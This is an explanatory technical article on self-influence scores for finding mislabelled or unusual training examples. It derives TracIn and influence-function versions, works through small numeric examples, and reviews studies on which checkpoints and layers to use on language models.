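# Self-influence scores for finding outliers in training data: how they work and where they fail

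## What a self-influence score is

A training example's self-influence score estimates how much training a model on that example changes the model's error on the same example. Engineers and researchers sort training sets by this score and inspect the highest-scoring examples first, looking for wrong labels, corrupted text or unusual content.

Reviewers need such a list because training datasets are often too large to check in full. Much of the data comes from web scraping or from annotators without expert knowledge. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) observes that datasets have grown faster than people's ability to curate them. Paracrawl, a web-crawled corpus for German-English translation, holds 100 million sentence pairs. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each pair would need about sixteen years without a break. Someone who has time to check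 only a few thousand examples needs a rule for choosing the worst ones.

*Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) uses the word "outlier" for training examples that are mislabeled, unlike the rest of the data, ambiguous, or simply hard. In each case, the other training examples do little to help the model predict the outlier, so the model has to learn it from the outlier itself. Self-influence is meant to measure how much the model relies on an example to predict that same example.

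Statisticians studied a similar question in the 1970s, asking how far a fitted regression moves when one observation is deleted, sometimes in datasets of only 24 observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the method to modern machine learning, mainly to trace a prediction on a test item back to the training items behind it. Koh and Liang had no test set for finding mislabelled emails in a spam dataset, so they measured each email's influence on itself. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used the name "self-influence" and proposed TracIn, a less compute-intensive way to calculate it.

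The influence of one example on a different example is called cross-influence. Most research on influence estimates concerns cross-influence, because most researchers want to know which training documents contributed to a given output. Earlier studies retrained a model with small changes, such as a new random seed, and compared the two rankings of training examples by their influence on a fixed test item. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.07. Bejan and colleagues ran a comparable test on self-influence and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.95. So a finding that "influence scores are unreliable" may not apply to self-influence, and success in tracing outputs to documents does not prove that self-influence finds bad data.

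### Loss, gradient and checkpoint

Training a model means searching for good values of its parameters, the adjustable numbers it contains. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30.

The gradient of the loss on a training example is a list with one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent computes this gradient and subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters, which lowers the loss on that example. The multiplier is called the learning rate. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, and engineers commonly save copies of all the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals.

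### From a drop in loss to a squared length

TracIn starts from an idealised piece of bookkeeping. Write w for the parameters, z for a training example and z′ for the example whose loss is of interest. Suppose that training uses one example at a time. Whenever it uses z, the parameters move from wₜ to wₜ₊₁, and the loss ℓ on z′ changes a little. The influence of z on z′ is the total drop over all the steps that used z:

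influence(z, z′) = sum of [ ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′) ] over the steps t that used z

Under this definition, each training step uses exactly one example, so the influences of all the training examples on z′ add up to the total drop in its loss over training. But the definition is impractical, because someone would have to choose z′ in advance and measure its loss before and after every step.

The remedy is an approximation. Over a short step the loss is nearly a straight line, so its change is close to slope times distance:

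ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ ℓ(wₜ, z′) + ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, and the dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Gradient descent fixes the distance. With learning rate ηₜ, a step on z moves the parameters by −ηₜ∇ℓ(wₜ, z). Substituting this gives

drop in loss on z′ ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss per step. Real training averages the gradients of a batch of examples at each step, so each example gets credit for its share of the average.

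One obstacle remains, because nobody stores the parameters at every step. TracIn therefore uses the checkpoints as a sketch of the training run. It assumes that training visits each example once between one checkpoint and the next, and it evaluates both gradients at the saved parameters:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

The sum runs over the checkpoints i. For self-influence, set z′ equal to z. The inner product of a list with itself is the sum of its squared entries, which is the squared length of the gradient:

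self-influence(z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ‖∇ℓ(wᵢ, z)‖²

The score cannot be negative because learning rates are positive and squares are never negative. This means that, to first order, a training step on an example never increases the loss on that example. Cross-influence can have positive and negative terms that cancel, so small changes in a gradient's direction may affect it in a way that they cannot affect a sum of squares. This is one plausible reason why self-influence is more stable than cross-influence.

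In this formula, the score also depends only on the gradient's length, so a test that rescales all gradients to the same length removes the differences between scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated three influence estimates on language models, rescaled the gradients to length one so that a few enormous ones would not dominate. This is sensible for cross-influence, but it gives every example a self-influence of exactly 1, so the scores can't be used to rank examples.

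### A model with two parameters

Suppose a spam filter counts the prices and links in an email. It multiplies each count by a parameter, adds the results to get a total s, and gives the email a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) of being spam. At the first checkpoint, the parameters are (1, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1.

One email has counts (2, 1), so s = 2 and the filter gives "spam" a probability of 0.881. An annotator has mistakenly labelled it "not spam". The filter gives that label a probability of only 0.119, so the loss is 2.127. In this kind of model, the size of each gradient entry is the count times the probability of the other label, here "spam". The gradient is therefore 0.881 × (2, 1) = (1.762, 0.881), and its squared length is 3.88. Multiplying the squared length by the learning rate gives the predicted drop in the email's own loss after one step on it, 0.388. The actual step moves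 the parameters to (0.824, −0.088) and lowers the loss to 1.750, a drop of 0.377.

A second email has the same counts and the right label. Its gradient is −0.119 × (2, 1) = (−0.238, −0.119), with a squared length of 0.071, and the email contributes only 0.007.

By the second checkpoint the parameters have reached (0.5, −0.5) and the learning rate has fallen to 0.05. The same arithmetic gives 0.097 for the mislabelled email and 0.036 for the correct one.

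| Email | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts (2, 1), wrong label | 0.388 | 0.097 | 0.485 |
| Counts (2, 1), right label | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.043 |

The wrong label has raised the score about elevenfold, mostly through the poor prediction at the first checkpoint.

A third email has counts (1, 0) and is correctly labelled "spam". Its gradient at the first checkpoint is (−0.269, 0), and the inner product with the mislabelled email's gradient is −0.474. A step on the mislabelled email therefore raises the loss on the third by about 0.047. In Pruthi and colleagues' terms, the mislabelled email is an opponent of the third email and a strong proponent of itself. They expected mislabelled examples in general to behave this way, and tested the score by planting wrong labels in image datasets and counting how many ranked near the top.

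### The version that imagines the example gone

Koh and Liang instead began by asking how the model would change without a given training example z. The exact answer is the leave-one-out effect, which is the loss on z of a model trained on everything except z, minus the loss on z of a model trained on all the data. Computing this for every example in a training set of n takes n + 1 training runs, which rules it out for any large model.

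The influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model. Suppose that training has reached the minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero. Now give z a little extra weight ε. Its gradient g upsets the balance, and the parameters shift by some small amount Δ until the average gradient cancels the new pull. How far they shift depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The balance condition is HΔ = −εg, so Δ = −εH⁻¹g. Removing z from the average amounts to setting ε = −1/n. The parameters then move by H⁻¹g/n, and the loss on z rises by approximately

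(1/n) gᵀH⁻¹g

The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so a ranking needs only gᵀH⁻¹g. (Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign, because they report the effect of adding weight to z.)

The inverse Hessian can change how examples rank. Suppose two examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2), and H is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25. Both gradients have squared length 4, so a score based only on the gradients at this one point would be the same for both. The influence function gives 4/4 = 1 for the first and 4/0.25 = 16 for the second. Koh and Liang explain the difference as resistance from the other training examples. Moving the first parameter would raise the average loss steeply, so the other examples keep it near its current value whether or not the first example is there. Moving the second parameter would raise the average loss much less, so its value depends heavily on the second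 example. Replacing H with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally curved, reduces the formula to the squared length of the gradient.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, since engineers stop training early and the loss surface has flat and downward-curving directions. Downward-curving directions can even make gᵀH⁻¹g negative. The standard fix, called damping, adds a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian H or of a better-behaved substitute for it. Koh and Liang tried damping on a small image network with 2,616 parameters, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes they measured by retraining. But they tested cross-influence, on a misclassified test image, and they started the retraining from the already trained parameters.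 That starting point matters because the gap between adjusting a finished model and training a new one from scratch is one of the main errors for deep networks listed in Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2022 survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. The survey also reports an argument by Bae and colleagues that influence functions in deep networks instead estimate the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were.

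The two versions of self-influence therefore measure different things. TracIn keeps the dataset fixed and measures how much training steps on z reduce the loss on z. The influence function estimates how much worse the model would predict z if z had been left out of the dataset. The difference is clearest with duplicates. If a dataset contains five copies of a corrupted record, deleting one changes almost nothing, so its leave-one-out effect is close to zero. TracIn still gives each copy a positive score for as long as its gradient is not zero. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage of TracIn, since the copies together do affect the model. For self-influence, the advantage is probably smaller than it sounds, because a model fits a repeated record sooner and the record's gradient then shrinks.

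### Why the second question is about memorization

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph labeled "chair". A network trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair", but a network trained only on the rest of the data will not, because nothing else in the data supports that label. The first network can only have learned the answer from this one example, so it is reasonable to say that it memorized the example.

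*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines the memorization of an example as the probability that a model trained with it predicts its label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. The paper also calls this quantity self-influence. It is the leave-one-out effect, measured with accuracy instead of loss and averaged over the randomness of training. If the two probabilities for the cat are 0.98 and 0.01, its memorization is 0.97. An ordinary cat photograph labelled "cat" might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because the model can learn to label it correctly from thousands of other cat photographs.

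"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates that measuring self-influence directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models that had seen an example with those that had not. The high-scoring examples were a mixture of mislabelled images and correctly labelled but atypical ones. The definition does not separate the two, because in both cases the rest of the data does not support the example's label.

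TracIn's score supports a weaker conclusion. A large gradient shows that the model had something to learn from the example at that checkpoint, but the model might have been able to learn the same thing from other examples.

Self-influence does not fully measure what a model has stored, even when it is computed by actual retraining. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique and 500 formed groups of five near-duplicates, in which four of the answers each had one token replaced with a random one. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet when prompted with the question, the models reproduced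 the answers from the duplicated groups far more closely, with a text-overlap score of 0.363 compared with 0.070 for unique records. A low self-influence score from retraining can therefore mean either that the model predicts the example from general regularities or that it has memorized the text from near-copies.

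## Why badly predicted examples get high scores

When Pruthi and colleagues listed the training texts that most worked against a text classifier's answer, they left out every text the classifier got wrong. Such texts have a high loss and therefore large gradients, so they turn up as strong proponents or opponents of many different test items. This makes it harder to trace a single answer, but it can help find bad labels. The length of the gradient also depends on factors other than the loss, which a short calculation can identify exactly for the last layer of a classifier.

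### Prediction error times the size of the features

Most classifiers, and nearly all language models, end in a softmax layer. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers h, its features. The last layer holds a matrix W with one row wₖ for each possible label k. The inner product zₖ = wₖ · h is the label's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

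If the recorded label is y, the loss is −ln p_y, which equals ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y. Raising the logit of any other label k raises the loss at the rate pₖ. Raising z_y changes the loss at the rate p_y − 1, which is negative. These rates form the vector p − e_y, where e_y is 1 at label y and 0 elsewhere.

Row wₖ affects the loss only through zₖ, so the gradient for that row is entry k of p − e_y multiplied by h. Squaring every entry and adding up gives

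‖∇ℓ‖² = ‖p − e_y‖² ‖h‖²

The squared gradient length is the prediction error times ‖h‖², the squared length of the feature vector. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, derived this for a model with a single softmax layer, and it holds exactly for the last layer of any larger classifier. If the layer also adds a constant to each logit, ‖h‖² becomes ‖h‖² + 1.

The two factors matter at different stages of training. An untrained network gives every label roughly the same probability, so the error factor is about the same for all examples and the ranking depends on the features. Kirsch confirmed this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Before training, the gradient length closely followed the size of the input image. After a few passes through the data, it followed the error factor instead.

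A 2021 paper by Paul and colleagues reported that gradient lengths in untrained networks were good enough to choose which images to keep. Kirsch could not reproduce this, and choosing images that way did no better than choosing at random. He found a likely cause, an old software bug that loaded the latest checkpoint when the code requested the one from step zero. A checkpoint from before training therefore gives almost no information about whether a label is right.

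### How the error factor follows the loss

The error factor has one term for the recorded label and one for each of the others:

‖p − e_y‖² = (1 − p_y)² + Σ pₖ² over the labels k other than y

The other labels share a probability of 1 − p_y. The sum of their squares is largest when one label holds all of it, and smallest when they share it equally. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, use this to prove limits on the gradient, which in squared form are

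N/(N − 1) × (1 − p_y)² ≤ ‖p − e_y‖² ≤ 2(1 − p_y)²

where N is the number of labels. For a language model, N is the size of the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, so the lower limit is practically (1 − p_y)². Because p_y = e^(−loss), both limits depend only on the loss.

| Loss | p_y | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
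| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.155 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.400 | 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.903 | 1.806 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.995 | 1.990 |

At low loss, the limits grow with the square of the loss, so raising the loss from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies them by about 90. Raising it from 3 to 6 increases them by only about 10%, even though the model gives the label a probability twenty times smaller at loss 6 than at loss 3. The error factor therefore separates well-predicted examples from badly predicted ones, but hardly distinguishes among the badly predicted ones.

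Between the limits, the order depends on how the model distributes the rest of the probability. Suppose a training text says that the capital of France is Lyon, where the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Lyon" 0.01. The error factor is about 0.99² + 0.95² = 1.88. Another text introduces a neighbour called Marek, a name that is merely hard to guess. The model gives Marek and 99 other names 0.01 each, so the factor is 0.99² + 99 × 0.01² = 0.99. Both tokens have a loss of 4.61, but the factual error gets almost twice the score of the name.

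This suits someone looking for mistakes. It also means that a higher loss does not guarantee a higher score, even when the features are equally large. An example with a loss of 1.3 has an error factor of 1.06 if all the remaining probability is on one other label. An example with a loss of 6 has a lower error factor, 0.995, if the remaining probability is spread over a whole vocabulary.

### When large features outweigh a wrong label

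With only two labels, the other label always holds all the remaining probability, so the error factor is exactly 2(1 − p_y)². Take a mislabelled item to which the model gives p_y = 0.02, with ‖h‖² = 10. Its score at this checkpoint, leaving out the learning rate, is 2 × 0.98² × 10 = 19.2. An ambiguous but correctly labelled item has p_y = 0.5 and ‖h‖² = 40, which gives 2 × 0.5² × 40 = 20. The ambiguous item outranks the wrong label, although its loss is 0.69 and the mislabelled item's is 3.91. (The spam filter described earlier has one list of parameters where a softmax layer has two rows. That halves every score and leaves the order alone.)

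The feature factor belongs in the formula because a training step on an item with large features changes the item's own prediction more. The step changes the weights in proportion to h, and the logits then respond in proportion to h again. But features can be large for reasons unrelated to the label. For example, in a model that works directly on pixel values, brightening a photograph makes its features larger. Only experiments that compare the score with plain loss can show whether the feature factor helps or hurts in finding bad labels.

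### Leverage and Cook's distance

Linear regression has the same two factors, and statisticians worked out long ago what the Hessian adds in that case. The model predicts w · x for an input x, the residual r is the label minus the prediction, and the loss is r²/2. The gradient is −r x, so the gradient-only score is r²‖x‖². The influence-function score is r² xᵀH⁻¹x, where the Hessian H is the average of x xᵀ over the n training inputs.

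Dividing xᵀH⁻¹x by n gives the point's leverage, v. *Influence Sketching* (2016) describes leverage as a measure of how extreme a point's position is among the features, and notes that it always lies between 0 and 1. If a point's label changes by one unit, its fitted value changes by v. The estimated leave-one-out effect is then r²v, the squared residual times the leverage.

For least squares, the exact effect of deleting a point is known, so the estimate is easy to check. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, quote a 1982 formula for this effect by Cook and Weisberg. It implies that deleting a point with leverage v increases its residual from r to r/(1 − v). With r = 1 and v = 0.01, the loss on the point rises by 0.0102, and the estimate is 0.01. With r = 1 and v = 0.9, the residual grows to 10 and the loss rises by 49.5, but the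 estimate is only 0.9. A point with high leverage pulls the fit toward itself, so its residual is much smaller while it is in the data than after it is deleted.

Cook's distance, the standard measure of influence in regression, includes this correction. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) writes it as

D = r²v / (k s² (1 − v)²)

where k is the number of parameters and s² the variance of the noise. It measures how far all the fitted values move when one point goes, whereas self-influence concerns only the loss on that point. But k and s² are the same for every point, so when all the leverages are small, Cook's distance and r²v put the points in nearly the same order. As v approaches 1, Cook's distance grows without limit and r²v does not.

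Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that several early statistical methods did not use leverage and picked the point with the largest residual as the most likely outlier. This is correct if the data are normally distributed and outliers come from a shift in the mean. Cook and Weisberg proved that under other assumptions, such as a larger variance for the outlier, the most likely outlier may not have the largest residual.

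### What dropping the Hessian changes

Suppose H is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, and two points, (10, 0) and (0, 0.5), both have a residual of 1.

| Point | Without the Hessian, r²‖x‖² | With the Hessian, r²xᵀH⁻¹x |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 100 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 25 |

The order reverses because the Hessian version measures each feature against its usual size, while the gradient-only version uses its raw value. The first entry of H is the average squared value of the first feature, so a typical value is about 10, and the point (10, 0) is ordinary. A typical value of the second feature is about 0.1, so 0.5 is five times the usual size. In a dataset of 1,000 points, the leverages would be 0.001 and 0.025.

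For a general model, *GEX* (Kim, Kim and Yang) writes the Hessian version as a sum over directions in parameter space, where each term is the squared gradient component in that direction divided by the curvature in that direction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says it is hard, if not impossible, to decide on principle whether this version or TracIn is better, and leaves the choice to experiments.

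Koh and Liang tested cross-influence without the Hessian on a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the prediction on a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative, so their inner products aren't either. With the Hessian, many of the 7s were harmful. For self-influence, dropping the Hessian changes the sizes and order of the scores, but not their signs as long as the loss curves upwards in every direction.

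Pruthi and colleagues computed gradient-only self-influence for a network that predicts Californian house prices, and their results fit this account. Densely populated places had the highest scores and sparsely populated ones the lowest. If isolation alone raised the score, sparsely populated places should have scored highest. Perhaps prices in cities vary in ways that the network's inputs do not capture, which would leave large residuals there.

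Damping moves the Hessian version back towards the gradient-only one. In the table above, adding 1 to both entries of H changes the scores to 0.99 and 0.25, so (10, 0) has the higher score again. Any damping above about 0.24 has this effect. Two people who use influence functions on the same model can therefore get different rankings if they choose different damping values.

Neither version leaves a clear gap between good and bad examples. Kim and colleagues trained a small network on two rings of points, with ten extra points of one class in the middle, surrounded by the opposite class. Leave-one-out retraining put these ten in a separate group with high self-influence. The influence-function scores ordered 99.5% of the pairs correctly but formed one continuous group. Kim and colleagues explain this with a theorem: if gradients follow a bell curve or a related distribution, the distribution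 of any score that squares them has a single peak. Their support for the premise is weak because the very low p-values they cite from a normality test are evidence against a bell curve. Even without the theorem, a histogram of the scores may not show where the errors end.

### The residual in every version

The split into residual and leverage extends beyond linear regression. Geertsema and Geertsema prove that, for squared-error and logistic loss, a training point's influence on any prediction equals its residual times the sensitivity of that prediction to the point's label. This holds exactly, even for neural networks, wherever the training loss is flat and the Hessian has an inverse. In self-influence, the residual appears twice, once from the training step and once from the loss, so the Hessian version is again the squared residual times a generalised leverage. They add that every checkpoint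 term in TracIn also contains the residual. A point that the model fits exactly therefore scores zero, however much the fit depends on it.

A high self-influence score can mark a label as suspicious, but it contains no information about what the right label would be. Geertsema and Geertsema trained a classifier on 2,000 handwritten digits, moved part of one training label to another class, retrained, and repeated this for many labels. The sensitivities without the residual predicted the resulting changes well, with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Influence scored −0.20, which is worse than always guessing the average change, partly because it has the same value whichever class the label moves to.

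### Rescaling the parameters

The gradient-only score depends on the units of the parameters. Recording the second feature in centimetres instead of metres changes the point (0, 0.5) to (0, 50) and makes the matching parameter a hundred times smaller, but every prediction stays the same. The point's gradient-only score still rises from 0.25 to 2,500, above the other point's score of 100. The second entry of H also rises, from 0.01 to 100, so the Hessian version stays at 2,500/100 = 25. With damping, the Hessian version also depends on the units, because the added constant does not change with them.

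Neural networks allow the same thing between layers. In many networks, an engineer can double all the weights and constants of one layer and halve the weights of the next without changing any output. The gradient then halves for the first layer and doubles for the second. Suppose example A has squared gradient lengths of 4 and 1 in the two layers, and example B has 1 and 3. A has the higher total, 5 to 4. After the rescaling, A's total is 1 + 4 = 5 and B's is 0.25 + 12 = 12.25, so B has the higher total.

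*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) studies this problem for network components, which engineers sometimes rank by gradient size to decide what to remove. When a network stores its weights as products of factors, rescaling the factors can move a chosen set of components to the top of the ranking without changing any prediction. The example of A and B shows that rankings of training data have the same weakness.

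One defence of the gradient-only score applies only to models trained with plain gradient descent, which has this dependence too. After the rescaling, a step on B lowers its loss by more than before, and TracIn estimates that drop. Most language models are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, and Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula should change to match the optimiser.

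### Deeper layers

Part of the decomposition also holds exactly below the last layer. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) shows that for any fully connected layer with one input vector a, the squared gradient length is ‖δ‖²‖a‖², where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before any activation function. The squared length for the whole network is the sum over its layers.

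The link between δ and the loss stops being exact in earlier layers. In the last layer, δ is p − e_y. As it passes backwards, each layer stretches or shrinks it by an amount that depends on the example. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to a layer's activations still lies between two multiples of 1 − p_y, provided that each layer's stretching stays between fixed positive limits. But these limits multiply across layers. If each of 30 layers can stretch δ by anything from 0.8 to 1.25, the upper bound is about 650,000 times the lower one, even before including the factor of √2 from the last layer. The bounds are then too far apart to determine which of two examples ranks higher.

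The assumption also fails at the LM head, the layer that produces a language model's logits. This layer maps a few thousand features to a logit for every token in the vocabulary, so backpropagation compresses the error into far fewer dimensions. If two tokens have identical rows in W, one of them is correct, and the model splits all its probability between them, the error at the logits is large but the gradient passed to the layers below is zero. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) argues that this compression discards most of the training signal.

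Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, cites a measurement that often only 1–5% of the gradient's length gets through the LM head. His own experiments did not show that this harms training, and he points out that the part that doesn't get through still trains the head. For self-influence, it matters whether the share that gets through differs between examples. If it were 1% for one example and 5% for another, gradients of equal length at the logits would have squared lengths that differ by a factor of 25 just below the head.

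Measurements nevertheless show that less probable tokens tend to have longer gradients. Yang and colleagues grouped tokens into four bands by probability while training the language model Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. The gradient length over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) also found that low-probability tokens dominated on mathematics problems when the model learned from text it had just produced. With older text the pattern reversed, because that training method cuts off large updates, which ordinary next-token training does not do.

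Both results come from reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training text, so even an unlikely token is one the model sampled. A corrupted web page can contain tokens that the model would almost never generate. The measurements also compare averages over many tokens, and the pattern can easily fail to hold between two individual tokens.

*Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) gives a reason for this tendency. It proposes that careful initialisation and normalisation keep the other factors similar across examples, so the last layer captures most of the variation in gradient length. Many language models also normalise h just before the head, so ‖h‖² varies less and the error factor determines more of the ordering.

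### A whole text at once

A training example for a language model is usually a text with many tokens, and every position has its own error δₜ and features hₜ. If the loss is the sum over positions (averaging divides the gradient by the number of tokens), the gradients add up before anyone squares them. For the head, this gives

‖∇ℓ‖² = Σₜ Σᵤ (δₜ · δᵤ)(hₜ · hᵤ)

where t and u both run over all positions. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) gives the same double sum for any linear layer. It is exact, but it is not the sum of the tokens' separate scores, because it also contains terms that pair different positions.

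Two texts with the same loss on every token can get very different scores. Suppose a text has two badly predicted tokens, each with a squared gradient length of 1. If their gradients are unrelated, the text scores 2. If the same misspelling occurs twice in nearly the same context, the gradients point in nearly the same direction and the text scores almost 4. If the gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel and the score is close to 0, although both tokens have a high loss.

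In the layers below the head, the errors of different tokens mix further. Attention, which carries information between positions, lets later predictions use earlier words. During backpropagation, the error at one position therefore includes contributions from the losses of later tokens. A garbled word near the start of a text can receive a large error in these layers because it makes the following words hard to predict.

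## Computing the score on a language model

Training a language model already takes a forward pass, which computes the loss on each text, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Scoring repeats both passes at saved checkpoints and leaves out the update to the parameters. The procedure has six steps, most of which involve a choice:

1. Choose the checkpoints: how many, and from which part of training.
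2. Choose the parameters: all of them, one layer, or the small matrices that LoRA adds.
3. Load a checkpoint, switch off dropout and any other randomness, and run the model forward and backward on each text. The loss can be the sum or the mean over the text's tokens, which changes how the score depends on length.
4. Compute the squared length of each text's own gradient. The options are to form the gradient and square its entries, to work out the length from numbers that the backward pass produces anyway, or to estimate it from a random projection.
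5. Multiply by the learning rate at that checkpoint, or use weights that match the optimiser. Keep this one number and discard the gradient.
6. Repeat for the other checkpoints, add up each text's numbers, and sort.

The texts can come from outside the model's training set. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the formula also estimates what a training step on any other example would have done at those checkpoints. Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, trained the multilingual model mT5 on randomly chosen web text for 200,000 steps. They then used its scores on a larger pool of web text to decide what a second model should train on.

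### Which checkpoints

Pruthi and colleagues planted wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and looked at the top 10% of the ranking at three checkpoints. The top 10% contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at the checkpoint from the 30th pass through the data, and more mislabelled trucks at the one from the 150th. They think the network learned different classes at different times. This fits the error factor described earlier, because a wrong label stands out most when the model is confident of the right one. A language model may also learn common English long before it learns a rare language, and until it learns that language, a garbled sentence in it looks much like a correct one.

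"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" recommends taking checkpoints from phases where the loss falls steadily, and taking more of them where it falls faster. It recommends avoiding the beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and the period after convergence, when gradients are tiny. It also warns that using only the final model could give noisy results. On handwritten digits, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with scores computed at every step than scores from the last checkpoint did, although this test used cross-influence rather than self-influence. The exact learning rates seem to matter less, since weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

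The warning about late checkpoints applies mainly to models trained on the same data many times. A large language model is usually trained on most of its pretraining text once or a few times, so its gradients on that text don't vanish.

Late checkpoints also represent the steps around them better. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They measured how far a text's update moves the parameters towards their final values, and one term of this measure is proportional to self-influence. They computed the measure exactly at each step and then again from the nearest earlier checkpoint. The correlation between the two was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 between steps 10,000 and 11,000, and 0.95 between steps 100,000 and 101,000. For pretraining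 data, checkpoints from the middle and later parts of the run are therefore safer, and early checkpoints are useful only if they are close together.

### Which layers

The last layer takes the least compute to score, because its errors and features are available straight after the forward pass. Pruthi and colleagues used it for their larger image and text models. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues that the last layer is a poor choice for language and recommends the first, the word embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers.

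Their argument concerns parameters that nearly every example uses. Different examples pull such a parameter in different directions, so it barely moves during training. It still adds large positive and negative amounts to the influence scores, which makes the scores worse at telling examples apart. Yeh and colleagues call this the cancellation effect and measure it for a group of parameters W by

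C(W) = (sum of η‖∇ℓ‖ over all examples and checkpoints) / (total distance that W moved between checkpoints)

where the gradient covers only the parameters in W. In a small news classifier, the 102 bias parameters, which are constants added to a layer's outputs, had a larger total gradient than the other 21,120 parameters outside the embeddings. Yet they moved only about a sixth as far.

To compare layers, Yeh and colleagues deleted the training texts that seemed most helpful for a test text, retrained the classifier, and measured the change in its output for the right class. They did the same for the texts that seemed most harmful. The output should fall after the first deletion and rise after the second.

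| Layers used | Cancellation ratio | Change after deleting "helpful" texts | Change after deleting "harmful" texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Using the last layer worked badly, and using all layers worked about as well as using only the first. Yeh and colleagues limit their finding to models trained as a whole to produce one classification, and say it may not hold for models that generate text.

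This kind of cancellation can't happen in self-influence, because every parameter adds a square. Parameters with a high cancellation ratio still add to the score, but they change the ranking only if they add disproportionately to some examples' scores. Yeh and colleagues illustrate their argument with a model in which each example has its own weight and all examples share a bias that never changes. If the derivative of an example's loss with respect to the model's output is r, its self-influence is r² without the bias and 2r² with it, so including the bias doesn't change the ranking.

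The gradients from tokens in a single text can still cancel each other, as described earlier. This can also happen in the embedding layer, because if a word occurs ten times, the gradient for its row is the sum over all ten positions.

Later evidence is against the 2022 argument, even for cross-influence. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added noise to the training data for eight language-understanding tasks and fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence on a validation set, retrained, and measured accuracy. The cancellation ratio barely predicted this accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.4 and 0.3. Early and middle attention layers usually worked best and the output layer worst, but on Llama-3.2 1B, no layer's scores worked better than removing examples at random. Researchers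 still use the embedding layer, for instance in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), which cites the 2022 work.

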